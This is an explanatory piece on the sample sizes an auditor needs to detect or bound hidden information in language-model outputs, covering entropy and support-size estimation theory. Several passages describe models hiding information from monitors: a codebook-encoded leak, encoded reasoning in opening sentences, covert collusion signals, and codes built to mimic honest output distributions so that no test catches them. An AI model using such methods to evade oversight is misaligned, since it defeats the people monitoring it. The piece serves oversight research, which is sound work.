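# How many samples an auditor needs to certify hidden information in AI outputs

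## What an audit for hidden information tries to establish

In an audit for hidden information, an auditor, human or machine, tries to find out whether an AI system's output carries information its readers cannot see. The system is usually a large language model, a program that extends a text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The auditor works mainly from samples, which are complete outputs of the system. The number of samples needed depends heavily on what the auditor wants to claim and on what the auditor knows or is allowed to inspect besides the text.

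Much of today's oversight of AI consists of reading what models write, including the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call this "chain of thought" the most informative monitoring signal at present, but they expect it to degrade. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported from the institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Hidden information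 threatens monitorability because people can read all of a system's text and still miss the information.

### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. Its modern study starts from a puzzle of the early 1980s. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through notes that the warden's people carry. The warden passes a note only if he can read it. Encryption doesn't help the prisoners, because it hides a message's meaning but not its presence. The warden allows notes because he hopes to slip in a forged one, so the prisoners insist on authentication, extra digits that prove who wrote each note.

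In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Gustavus Simmons described how the prisoners in his puzzle can cheat. If a note carries r bits of authentication, they can use l of those bits for a secret message. The visible message doesn't change, but protection against forgery drops to r − l bits. With 20 bits of authentication, a blind forgery passes about once in a million tries; after the prisoners divert 5 bits, it passes about once in 33,000. Simmons added that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be as difficult as breaking the underlying cipher.

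For language models, the auditor takes the warden's place. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which the auditor must judge whether a message hides information using only the message and a description of what innocent messages look like.

### Steganography, encoded reasoning and covert coordination

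*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gives a simple example of steganography. A model has learned proprietary investment information from its training data. A user wants that information, but a monitor checks the model's replies for leaks. The model writes a bland reply whose wording encodes the information, using a codebook it shares with the user.

Encoded reasoning is written reasoning that helps the model but whose useful content a monitor cannot read, and it needs no second party. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a small example by training GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with its users' politics. The users' biographies indicated their politics only indirectly, by giving a birth year, an age, and whether the user liked the president elected when they were that age. To answer correctly, the model first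 had to work out the election year. Roger and Greenblatt gave each of 18 possible years its own opening sentence, so that "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. Models that wrote the matching opening agreed with the user more often than models that answered directly. Models that wrote a random opening did no better than those that answered directly, so the benefit came from the code, not the extra words.

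Researchers use the terms "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning differently. Anwar and colleagues treat them as the same thing. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use "encoded" for reasoning in an illegible format with no attempt at disguise, and "steganographic" for computation inside text that seems to be about something else. They note that nobody has yet observed the disguised kind in a production model. The broader definition is more useful to an auditor, because the reader can't follow the reasoning in either case, but the two kinds leave different traces. Gibberish is easy to notice, but it is weak evidence of hidden information. Anwar and colleagues point out that strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and they regard the odd vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as unexplained.

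Covert coordination means that several agents act jointly through signals or conventions an observer does not recognise. Suppose two agents manage rival portfolios and exchange routine market notes. One signs off with "regards" on days when it is about to sell, and the other then sells too. Motwani and colleagues show why training could favour this. Let an agent's score be the sum of a primary goal, such as the value of the portfolio, and a condition, such as not committing fraud. If collusion raises the first term and only detected collusion lowers the second, then secret collusion scores highest, honest behaviour next and open collusion last. This argument does not assume any intent to deceive. Agents can also coordinate without a message if each would settle on the same obvious choice, called a focal point. They then already share a convention, and an auditor who searches their notes for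 a code will not find one.

### A model as a probability distribution

For a fixed prompt and fixed model settings, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every step, and the software draws one. The probability of a complete output is the product of these probabilities for its tokens. Statistically, the system is therefore a loaded die with k faces, where k is the number of distinct outputs it could give in that setting, and a sample is one throw. The output probabilities of an honest system are called the reference distribution. A system hides information when it lets a secret influence which output is drawn.

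The reference distribution is often the weak point. A developer may be able to supply one for a known model answering a known prompt. Anwar and colleagues argue that building one for reasoning text is circular, because collecting benign traces requires already having a way to tell which traces are benign. Normal reasoning also differs from model to model, so one model's traces are a poor standard for another's.

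Five quantities describe such distributions, and small cases are enough to show how they behave.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an output is. An output with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average surprise. If an assistant opens its replies with "Sure" half the time, "Yes" a quarter of the time, and "Certainly" and "Of course" an eighth of the time each, the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits and the entropy is 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the four openings were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options. No code can make an output carry more bits, on average, than its entropy.

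Support size is the number of outputs with non-zero probability, which is 4 for that assistant. It can be large even when entropy is low. For example, a system that gives one reply 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 1,000 others has a support size of 1,001 and an entropy of about 0.18 bits.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If an honest assistant says "Sure" half the time and "Certainly" the other half, and the audited one says "Sure" three quarters of the time and "Certainly" the rest, the distance is 0.25. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no outputs in common.

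KL divergence is the log-ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over outputs of the audited system. In the same case it is ¾ log₂(1.5) + ¼ log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits, which is the evidence against honesty that a reply adds on average. The measure is asymmetric, and swapping the two assistants gives about 0.21 bits. It can also be infinite when the total variation distance is tiny. If the audited system produces, once in a million replies, something an honest system never would, the distance may be only a millionth, but one such reply is enough to show that the system isn't honest.

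Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. Suppose a coin toss sets a secret bit. When the bit is 1, the assistant says "Sure" three times in four, and when it is 0, it says "Certainly" three times in four. The opening then reveals 0.19 bits about the secret. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the outputs given the secret and the outputs overall. The assistant still says "Sure" and "Certainly" equally often overall, as the honest one does, so it leaks information even though its total variation distance from the reference is zero.

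### False alarms, misses and the worst case

An auditor can err by flagging an honest system, which is a false alarm, or by clearing one that hides something, which is a miss. Suppose a biased assistant opens with "Sure" three times in four, and the auditor sees one reply and raises a flag if it opens with "Sure". This rule gives a false alarm on half of honest assistants and a miss on a quarter of biased ones, so the two rates add up to 0.75. No rule that uses a single reply can achieve a lower sum, because the minimum is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 0.25 here. The auditor needs more samples to lower both rates together.

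When real cases are rare, even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 transcripts in 10,000 contain hidden information and the test has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even if it catches all ten, it also flags about 100 transcripts that contain none. UK AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* includes a version of this among its open problems. A model might occasionally translate its own coded reasoning into plain language on request, but a high fraction of its confessions would be false, and no one has yet found a reliable way to filter those out.

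Sample complexity is the smallest number of samples with which some method meets a stated accuracy and error probability in the worst case. An upper bound of n samples means that some method succeeds with n samples on every distribution in a stated class, such as all distributions over k outputs. A lower bound of n means that any method using fewer than n samples fails on at least one distribution in the class. The auditor might still get lucky and detect a clumsy code in the first reply. The lower bound also shrinks when the auditor can justify a smaller class.

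The worst case is also severe because the auditor must commit to a method before the hardest distribution is chosen. Roger and Greenblatt instead let the defender move second, reasoning that a developer would build the defence after the model's weights (its learned parameters) were final. Where that holds, a worst-case figure may be too pessimistic.

### Four different claims

The easiest claim to support is that something is hidden. A decoded message proves it, and a clear departure from the reference distribution suggests it, though a harmless software update can also cause such a departure. An auditor can have either kind of evidence without knowing how much is hidden.

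To show that at least a given number of bits are hidden, an auditor has to measure them, usually with a working decoder. Roger and Greenblatt had a model choose among 16 openings, which is a 4-bit message, and counted the fraction f of messages that came through intact. Assuming for simplicity that an n-bit message arrives either perfect or completely scrambled, the channel carries n − f log₂(1/f) − (1−f) log₂((2ⁿ−1)/(1−f)) bits. For n = 4, that is 4 bits when every message survives, about 1.05 when half do, and zero when one in sixteen does, which is the rate expected from guessing. Real errors seldom scramble the whole message, so the formula tends to underestimate the hidden information, which is safe for a lower bound. The auditor still has to allow for sampling error in f, which is estimated from a limited number of trials.

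Showing that at most a certain number of bits could be hidden is much harder, because the claim has to cover codes that nobody has tried. Entropy provides one such limit. A reply that is one of 16 equally likely sentences cannot carry more than 4 bits under any code. Without a limit of this kind, the claim tends to rest on an assumption. Roger and Greenblatt report that their best schemes carried no more than 3 bits per kilobyte after another model had paraphrased the text. As they acknowledge, this limits what models could hide only if their schemes are at least as good as any a model could use. UK AISI gives one reason to think practical limits may be tighter than theoretical ones. Cryptographically strong steganography usually takes computations much deeper than a language model can perform internally, and it is unclear whether training would produce them.

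"Nothing is hidden" is the third claim with the number set to zero, and a failed search alone cannot establish it. How much a failed search should lower the auditor's suspicion depends on how likely it was to find a code if one existed. An auditor who starts with a 10% suspicion should lower it to about 5% if the search would have caught half of all codes, but only to 9.9% if it would have caught one in a hundred. The auditor rarely knows this catch rate, because the search has been tested only on codes that somebody thought of. No test that compares outputs with a reference distribution can catch a code built to imitate that distribution exactly. To establish that nothing is hidden, the auditor needs an argument from outside the search, for instance that the system had no freedom in choosing its output.

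### What the auditor may inspect

Which of these arguments an auditor can use depends on the auditor's access. Motwani and colleagues distinguish between monitors that only read messages, monitors that can inject their own, and monitors that can inspect an agent's state and simulate it. A slightly different division is useful for counting samples.

- With outputs only, the auditor sees text and can count how often things occur. An output that turns up once might have a probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.
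- Log-probability access adds the probability that the system assigned to each output or token, so a single sighting is enough to tell those two apart. The figure has to describe the whole system. If the model rates all replies equally but somebody has tampered with the software that draws among them, the model's own log-probabilities will look honest.
- With chosen prompts and prefixes the auditor can repeat a question at will, or fix the first words of a reply and study what follows.
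- With the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) and the weights, the auditor can run the model again and check whether the same output comes back. Apart from small numerical differences between machines, an honest output has to. That leaves no room for a secret which entered after prompt, weights and seed were fixed, though it does not clear the weights themselves.

The outputs an auditor examines may include the model's reasoning or only its actions. Taylor and colleagues judge that watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but is not enough. They call methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

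A thousand samples can also be either a thousand replies to one prompt or one reply to each of a thousand prompts. Repeated replies to one prompt have frequencies that approach the system's probabilities for that prompt. With one reply per prompt, the auditor has a single sample from each of a thousand distributions, and pooling them can create apparent variation or hide a bias. If a system always answers prompt A with "Sure" and prompt B with "Certainly", an equal mix of the replies seems to have one bit of entropy, although the true figure for either prompt is zero. If it chooses "Sure" 75% of the time on half of the prompts and "Certainly" 75% of the time on the other half, the pooled replies split evenly. Logs from ordinary use mostly contain one reply per prompt, so an auditor with millions of transcripts may have just one sample from nearly every distribution in them.

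### One secret bit among 2⁴⁰ replies

An artificial example shows the role of knowledge. A reply has forty places where either of two wordings would work equally well, which gives 2⁴⁰ possible versions, about 1.1 trillion. An honest system produces each version with the same probability, so its entropy is 40 bits. A dishonest system uses the reply to signal one secret bit. The sender and receiver have split the versions into two equal halves, and the system picks its reply at random from the first half to signal 0 and from the second to signal 1.

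The split that serves as the code might depend on whether the number of second-choice wordings is even or odd. In that case, each wording, and even any 39 of them together, still looks perfectly random. The split might also follow no simple rule, and the number of possible splits has more than 300 billion digits.

The audit problem has four variants, which differ in how the secret behaves and what the auditor knows. In each, the auditor sees independent replies to the same prompt.

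1. The secret is constant and the auditor knows the code. All replies come from one half, where an honest system would use both equally. The entropy is 39 bits instead of 40, the total variation distance from the reference is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 1 bit. The auditor has only to note which half each reply belongs to.
2. The secret is constant and the auditor does not know the code. The distribution is the same as before, with the same distances from the reference. But the auditor cannot sort the replies into halves, and any one of them is a reply that an honest system could have given.
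3. The secret varies, a fresh coin toss for each reply, and the auditor never sees it. Both halves now turn up equally often, and every one of the 2⁴⁰ versions has its honest probability. The total variation distance from the reference is zero, while the mutual information between secret and reply is one full bit.
4. The secret varies in the same way, but the auditor knows its value for each reply, perhaps from having planted it in the system as a test. The code remains unknown. The auditor can put the replies sent under 0 in one pile and those sent under 1 in another, and ask whether the piles come from the same distribution. They have no version in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest there is.

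## Theory: estimating entropy and support size from samples

A reply's entropy limits how much hidden information it can carry on average, but the auditor has to estimate that entropy from counts. We assume that each sample is an independent reply to the same prompt and that the auditor sees only the text. The statistical literature mostly uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats.

### The plug-in estimator and its bias

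The plug-in estimator computes entropy by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. On average, its estimate is too low. Suppose an assistant opens with "Sure" or "Yes" equally often, so that the entropy is 1 bit, and an auditor sees two replies. Half the time the openings match and the estimate is 0 bits; otherwise it is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits. In larger cases, too, chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven on average than the true probabilities, which lowers the estimate. Outputs missing from the sample contribute nothing to it.

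When the number of samples n is much larger than the number of possible outputs k, the average shortfall is about (k − 1)/2n nats. With 1,000 possible outputs and 10,000 replies, that is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, with the number of distinct outputs seen in place of k. In the example with two replies, it raises the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.68 bits. It corrects only the leading term of the error. For k equally likely outputs, the next term is about k²/12n², which is negligible only if n is well above k.

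In the 40-bit example, k is about 1.1 trillion. Ten thousand replies form about 50 million pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 1.1 trillion, so the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 22,000. The auditor almost surely sees 10,000 different replies, each with a frequency of 1/10,000, and the plug-in estimate is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The true entropy is 40 bits for the honest system and 39 bits for one that signals a constant secret. When no reply repeats, the estimate depends only on the sample size, so a system with a thousand times as many possible replies would also yield 13.3 bits. The Miller–Madow correction raises the estimate to 14.0 bits, but the corrected figure also depends only on the sample size.

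### Plug-in and optimal error compared

*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2016) derives, up to constant factors, the worst-case squared error over distributions on k possible outputs, for both the plug-in estimator and the best possible estimator. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) independently constructs an estimator that achieves the same optimal rate without knowing k.

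| Estimator | Worst-case squared error | Holds once n exceeds a multiple of |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | (k/n)² + (log k)²/n | k |
| Best possible | (k/(n log k))² + (log k)²/n | k/log k |

Below the thresholds in the last column, the worst-case error does not shrink towards zero however large k and n become together.

The first term in each row is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The variance is the same in both rows because no method can avoid its source. For example, if an assistant gives a stock refusal two thirds of the time and otherwise picks one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely replies, each percentage point of error in the refusal rate shifts the calculated entropy by about 0.4 bits. The auditor's error in estimating that rate falls only as 1/√n.

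The best method improves on the plug-in estimator only by reducing bias. To come within ε nats, the plug-in estimator needs about k/ε samples and the best method about k/(ε log k), and each also needs at least about (log k)²/ε² because of the variance. According to Jiao and colleagues, the optimal estimator with n samples performs about as well as the plug-in estimator with n ln n. With 10,000 replies, it would therefore perform about as well as the plug-in estimator with 92,000.

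Ignoring constants, the better method reduces the requirement for the 40-bit system by a factor of 28, from about 1.1 trillion replies (k) to about 40 billion (k/ln k). At a thousand replies a second, collecting them would take 15 months instead of 35 years, so the method helps only an auditor who can collect for at least 15 months.

For small k, the choice of method matters less. The plug-in estimator matches the best possible rate once n reaches the order of k²/(log k)², which is about 21,000 replies for 1,000 possible outputs. An auditor with a fixed error tolerance can stop earlier, once k/n is small compared with that tolerance. Wu and Yang simulated four distributions over 100,000 outputs, including a uniform one and two whose probabilities fall off roughly as word frequencies do. With only 1,000 to 5,000 samples, their estimator and three other modern ones were clearly more accurate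 than Miller–Madow. With samples many times larger than k, even the uncorrected plug-in estimate was accurate.

Increasing confidence in an entropy estimate takes fewer extra samples than increasing its accuracy. An auditor can split the samples into batches, estimate the entropy from each batch and take the median. The chance of a bad estimate then falls exponentially with the number of batches, so reducing it from one in ten to one in a million multiplies the required sample size by a moderate constant and doesn't change how that size depends on k.

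### How the better estimators work

Dobrushin remarked in 1958 that entropy, a single number, should be easier to estimate than the whole list of probabilities. Paninski proved in 2004 that some method can estimate entropy with fewer than order k samples, but he did not construct one. Gregory and Paul Valiant then found an explicit method and showed that the number of samples needed is of order k/log k.

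The source of the gain is easiest to see in Wu and Yang's polynomial method. Entropy is the sum of p log(1/p) over all outputs, where p is an output's probability. The curve p log(1/p) is steep near zero, so small errors in small probabilities cause large errors in the estimate, and every estimator of p log(1/p) is biased. Powers of p are easy to estimate without bias. The share of pairs of replies in which both are a given output estimates p², the share of triples estimates p³, and so on. The method therefore replaces the curve near zero with a polynomial.

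1. Divide the replies at random into two halves. Use the counts in one half to sort outputs into rare and common, with the boundary at a constant times log k appearances.
2. For each common output, put its frequency in the other half into p log(1/p) and add 1/2n, which is that output's part of the Miller–Madow correction.
3. For each rare output, use the polynomial of degree about log k that stays closest to p log(1/p) over the range of small probabilities, and estimate each power of p from coincidences.
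4. Add everything up, and if the total falls outside the possible range from 0 to log k, move it to the nearer end.

A higher-degree polynomial follows the curve more closely, which reduces bias, but estimates of high powers of p are noisy because they depend on rare multiple coincidences. In their simulations with 100,000 outputs, Wu and Yang used a polynomial of degree 18 for outputs seen at most 18 times. They also did not split the sample into halves, which the proof requires but is apparently unnecessary in practice.

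The Valiants' method starts from the sample's "fingerprint", which is how many outputs appeared once, how many twice, and so on. It keeps the observed frequencies of common outputs. For the rest, it uses a linear program (an optimisation under linear constraints) to find a distribution whose expected fingerprint is close to the observed one, and then computes the entropy of that distribution. The number of samples it needs grows with k at the optimal rate, but it grows with the allowed error ε as 1/ε², when 1/ε is possible. Another of their estimators achieves 1/ε, but its guarantee covers only errors above k^(−0.03), which is 0.44 nats for k = 2⁴⁰.

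Profile maximum likelihood uses the whole fingerprint. It looks for the distribution that makes the observed pattern of repeats most probable, ignoring which output was which. *A Unified Maximum Likelihood Approach for Optimal Distribution Property Estimation* (Acharya, Das and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of four observations a, b, a, c. The observed frequencies are ½, ¼ and ¼, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. If these were the true probabilities, a sample of four would contain one output twice and two others once 37.5% of the time. A uniform distribution over five outputs would produce this pattern 57.6% of the time, more often than any other distribution, so the estimate is that two outputs remain unseen and the entropy is 2.3 bits.

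Acharya and colleagues proved that this one procedure is optimal up to constant factors for entropy, support size and two other properties, provided the required accuracy isn't too fine. A sample of n observations has at most about e^(3√n) possible fingerprints, so the procedure's error probability is at most that many times the error probability of the best specialised estimator. For these properties, specialised estimators can be designed with error probabilities small enough to remain small after this multiplication. Finding the exact maximum is hard, but a rough approximation to it has the same guarantee.

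These methods do not help the auditor of the 40-bit system. All three use only the fingerprint, and 10,000 different replies have the same fingerprint whether the system has 39 bits of entropy or 40. Given a cap of 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, profile maximum likelihood will return 40 bits in both cases, because the uniform distribution over all of them makes a sample without repeats most probable. That estimate comes from the cap the auditor supplied, just as the plug-in estimate of 13.3 bits came from the sample size.

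### Why no method can do better

To prove a lower bound, a statistician looks for two distributions with different entropies that produce nearly the same samples. An estimator will usually return the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

When outputs are unlabelled, the only useful information in a sample is how often outputs repeat. Suppose system A gives half of its k outputs a probability of 0.5/k each and the other half 1.5/k each, while system B chooses evenly among 80% of the k outputs, with a probability of 1.25/k each, and never produces the rest. The auditor doesn't know which outputs belong to which group. Two replies from the same system match with a probability of 1.25/k for both A and B, so counting matching pairs can't distinguish the systems, even though their entropies differ by 0.13 bits. Counting triples, or sets of three matching replies, can distinguish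 them, because three replies match with a probability of 1.75/k² for A and about 1.56/k² for B. But when k is 2⁴⁰, an auditor who has collected 100 million replies should expect no triples, and would need roughly a billion replies to see enough of them to tell A from B.

A and B have the same first and second moments, meaning that their average probability and average squared probability agree. Matching more moments makes the task harder. If the first L moments agree, only coincidences of L + 1 replies provide evidence, and these begin to appear after about k^(1 − 1/(L+1)) samples. That is k^(1/2) for one matching moment, k^(2/3) for two and k^(9/10) for nine. Wu and Yang let L grow in proportion to log k, which raises the requirement to k/log k.

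The two distributions must still differ in entropy after their moments are matched. The largest entropy gap between two distributions with L equal moments is at least twice the error of the best degree-L polynomial approximation to the logarithm over a corresponding range. If the probabilities can vary by a factor of about (log k)², that error stays above a fixed amount. The same approximation error therefore limits the better estimators and makes the hard pair possible, which is why the two bounds meet.

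### Knowing that entropy is low

The hard distributions in these proofs are spread over a huge number of outputs, and an assistant's replies to a simple question may not be. The auditor may know that the entropy is low, for example because the prompt leaves little choice. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015), in *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy*, found that such a guarantee makes the estimate easier only when n is already close to k. If the entropy is at most H and the auditor has k^(1−δ) samples, the worst-case error is still of the order of δH, compared with H for always answering "zero".

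Entropy is hard to estimate when a small probability is spread over many outputs. Suppose an assistant gives a stock reply 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely replies. Its entropy is 4.5 bits. In about a million replies, some 105,000 are not the stock reply, and almost certainly no two of these are alike. The plug-in estimate is then 2.1 bits, less than half the true value, even though the auditor has seen the stock reply 940,000 times.

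Language models also have no convenient limit on k. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for unlimited alphabets, an upper limit on the entropy is not enough to guarantee a small error. For every sample size, some distribution within the limit leaves an error proportional to the limit. The auditor can guarantee an error bound by also assuming a limit on a higher moment of the surprise, such as its average square, which restricts how much very improbable outputs can contribute to the entropy. The plug-in estimator is then as good as any, up to constants. When the assumption concerns the average square, however, the error shrinks only as 1/log n, so the auditor has to square the number of samples to halve it.

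### Counting the possible outputs

Support size, the number of outputs with non-zero probability, is impossible to estimate without a further assumption. A system could have a million extra outputs that together appear once in a trillion replies, and no realistic sample would show any of them. Statisticians therefore usually assume that every possible output has a probability of at least 1/k. This is a strong assumption for an audit, because a reply reserved for a rare signal is the kind that would fall below that minimum.

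Under the assumption, Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, distinguish three ranges. With more than about k log k samples, the auditor has probably seen every possible output and can count the distinct ones. For k = 2⁴⁰, this takes about 3 × 10¹³ replies. Between k/log k and k log k samples, that count is much too low, but a good estimate exists. Below k/log k, no method works reliably, for the same reason as with entropy. Systems A and B show this, since one has k possible outputs and the other 0.8k.

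A plain count of the distinct outputs seen needs about k log(1/ε) samples to come within εk of the true number, while the best method needs about (k/log k)(log(1/ε))². For a million possible outputs (k = 10⁶) and an error of 1% (ε = 0.01), the plain count needs 4.6 million samples. Wu and Yang's estimator needs about 620,000 according to their formula, which strictly holds only as k grows.

Their estimator counts an output seen many times as one, but gives outputs seen only a few times weights above or below one, so that the total makes up for those never seen. An output that has never appeared must have weight zero, since nobody knows how many such outputs there are, and this fixes one point of a polynomial. The remaining weights come from the polynomial that passes through that point and stays closest to zero over all the probabilities a rare output could have. Staying close to zero keeps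 the bias small. Chebyshev found polynomials with this property.

### Coverage and how far a sample reaches

An auditor can estimate the missing mass without assuming anything about k. The missing mass is the total probability of all outputs that have not yet appeared, which is also the chance that the next reply will be new. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on wartime work with Alan Turing. It is the number of outputs seen exactly once, divided by n. If 120 of 1,000 replies have no duplicate in the sample, the next reply has about a 12% chance of being new.

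The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass is accurate for any distribution. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculated that its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.608/n for n samples, even with an infinite alphabet. With 10,000 replies, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. In the 40-bit example, every reply appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, which is almost exactly right. An auditor who computes coverage before entropy will therefore know that the entropy estimate of 13.3 bits is meaningless.

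Good and Turing's method is also a standard tool for the related problem of assigning a probability to each individual output, including rare ones. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) proved in *Besting Good–Turing* that the method is not optimal for this problem. Their replacement estimates from the data how probabilities are distributed across outputs, needs no tuning, and was more accurate on English texts and US census data.

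Estimating how many new outputs a longer audit would find is a version of a problem Ronald Fisher encountered in the early 1940s. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. In 1956 Good and Toulmin gave a simple rule for estimating the number of new species, which alternately adds and subtracts these counts. For Corbet's table, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on gives an estimate of 75 new species.

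If the second sample is t times as large as the first, the rule multiplies the number of species seen i times by tⁱ before adding or subtracting. It works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the multipliers grow exponentially with i, and a few frequently seen outputs dominate the total. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) cut the sum off at a random point and averaged over the cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign largely cancel. They proved that this predicts the number of new outputs for t up to a multiple of log n, and that no method works for larger t on all distributions. The Valiants found the same limit with a different method, as *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) describes.

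The error bound grows as the second sample gets larger relative to the first. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error relative to the largest possible number of new outputs, and their basic bound on its square is proportional to n^(−1/t), where n is the size of the first sample and t is the size of the second as a multiple of n. With 10,000 replies and the constant set to one, the bound is 0.01 for a second sample twice as large. At t = ln n, about nine times as large, it is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting half the maximum. An auditor can therefore use 10,000 replies to estimate how many new outputs the next 20,000 will contain, but not how many will appear in the billions that a deployed system will write.

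Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about how the probabilities of rare outputs are distributed. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier work in assuming a power law, and estimates its exponent as the number of outputs seen once divided by the number of distinct outputs. If 10,000 replies contain 6,000 distinct ones, of which 3,000 appeared once, the exponent is 0.5, and a further million replies should produce about 6,000 × (√101 − 1), or 54,000, new outputs. Eriksson also supplies prediction intervals. Both the forecasts and the intervals depend on the power law holding for outputs nobody has observed, and someone hiding a signal in rare replies has no reason to make them fit it.

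Eriksson also relaxes the assumption that samples are independent, which fails when replies from one conversation resemble each other. Several of the results still hold if samples come in batches that are independent of each other and no larger than a fixed size. For an auditor who reads conversations, the number of conversations then matters more than the number of messages in them.

### Rényi entropies and the most likely output

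Ordinary (Shannon) entropy belongs to a family of measures named after Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi entropy of order α is log(Σpᵅ)/(1 − α), where p is the probability of each output and the sum runs over all outputs. Higher orders give more weight to probable outputs. Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. Order 2 gives collision entropy, which depends only on the chance that two replies are the same. As α grows without limit, the Rényi entropy approaches min-entropy, which is log(1/p) for the most likely output. If all k outputs are equally likely, every order gives log k.

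The number of samples needed to estimate these measures varies enormously, and two papers filled the last large gaps in 2026. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (Wang, 2026) determined the rates for every fixed order that is not a whole number. *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) covered all orders above 1 at once, including orders that grow with k, and its published proofs can be verified by the proof checker Lean. The table gives the rates for a fixed accuracy, with constants set to one in the last column.

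| Measure | Samples needed | For k = 2⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy of order ½ | k²/log k | 4 × 10²² |
| Shannon entropy | k/log k | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Rényi entropy of order 1½ | k/log k | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Collision entropy (order 2) | k^(1/2) | 1 × 10⁶ |
| Rényi entropy of order 3 | k^(2/3) | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Min-entropy | k log k | 3 × 10¹³ |

Whole-number orders from 2 upwards need fewer samples because counting pairs, triples and so on estimates the sum directly. Other orders need a polynomial approximation, as Shannon entropy does. With 2⁴⁰ outputs, the entropies of orders 2 and 2.01 never differ by more than 0.2 bits, so in practice an auditor can estimate order 2 in place of order 2.01. This avoids the extra sampling for order 2.01, which the table suggests would take tens of thousands of times as many samples.

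Collision entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, so a lower limit on collision entropy is also a lower limit on Shannon entropy. The auditor can get such a limit from the 10,000 different replies. If the collision entropy were below about 22 bits, a sample of this size would contain a repeat at least 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the Shannon entropy is at least 22 bits, but the sample sets no upper limit.

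*Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, July 2026) proved that estimating min-entropy takes on the order of k log k samples. Li and Wu had stated that it takes about k/log k, as Shannon entropy does, which is too low by a factor of about (log k)², or 770 for the 40-bit system. They had relied on a theorem of the Valiants that covers only properties that change little when the distribution as a whole changes little, and min-entropy isn't one of these. If one of k equally likely outputs becomes 40% more probable, with the difference taken evenly from the others, the distribution hardly changes for large k, but the min-entropy drops by almost half a bit.

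The same construction proves the lower bound. Any of the k outputs could be the favoured one, and in a small sample many ordinary outputs will by chance appear more often than it does. The favoured output stands out from the most frequent of the others only when each output has appeared on the order of log k times. With that many samples, the obvious method of taking the highest observed frequency already works.

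The auditor needs this many samples only when no output is common. If the auditor knows that the most likely reply has a probability of at least q, about (1/q) log(1/q) samples are enough for a fixed accuracy, whatever k is. An audit can therefore establish that a system is predictable with relatively few samples, but it needs 3 × 10¹³ to establish that none of a trillion replies is much more likely than the others.

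Min-entropy matters for hiding messages because it describes the worst case for the sender, while Shannon entropy describes the average. Suppose a system gives one fixed reply half of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 2⁴⁰ others. Its Shannon entropy is 21 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit. A sender who keeps these frequencies must send the fixed reply half of the time, and that reply conveys at most one bit. A scheme that must send several bits in every reply therefore cannot work, although one that waits for the other replies can send up to 40 bits at once. Cryptographers rate sources of random numbers by min-entropy for a similar reason, because one very likely value makes a key easy to guess even if the average uncertainty is large.

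### What an entropy estimate says about hidden content

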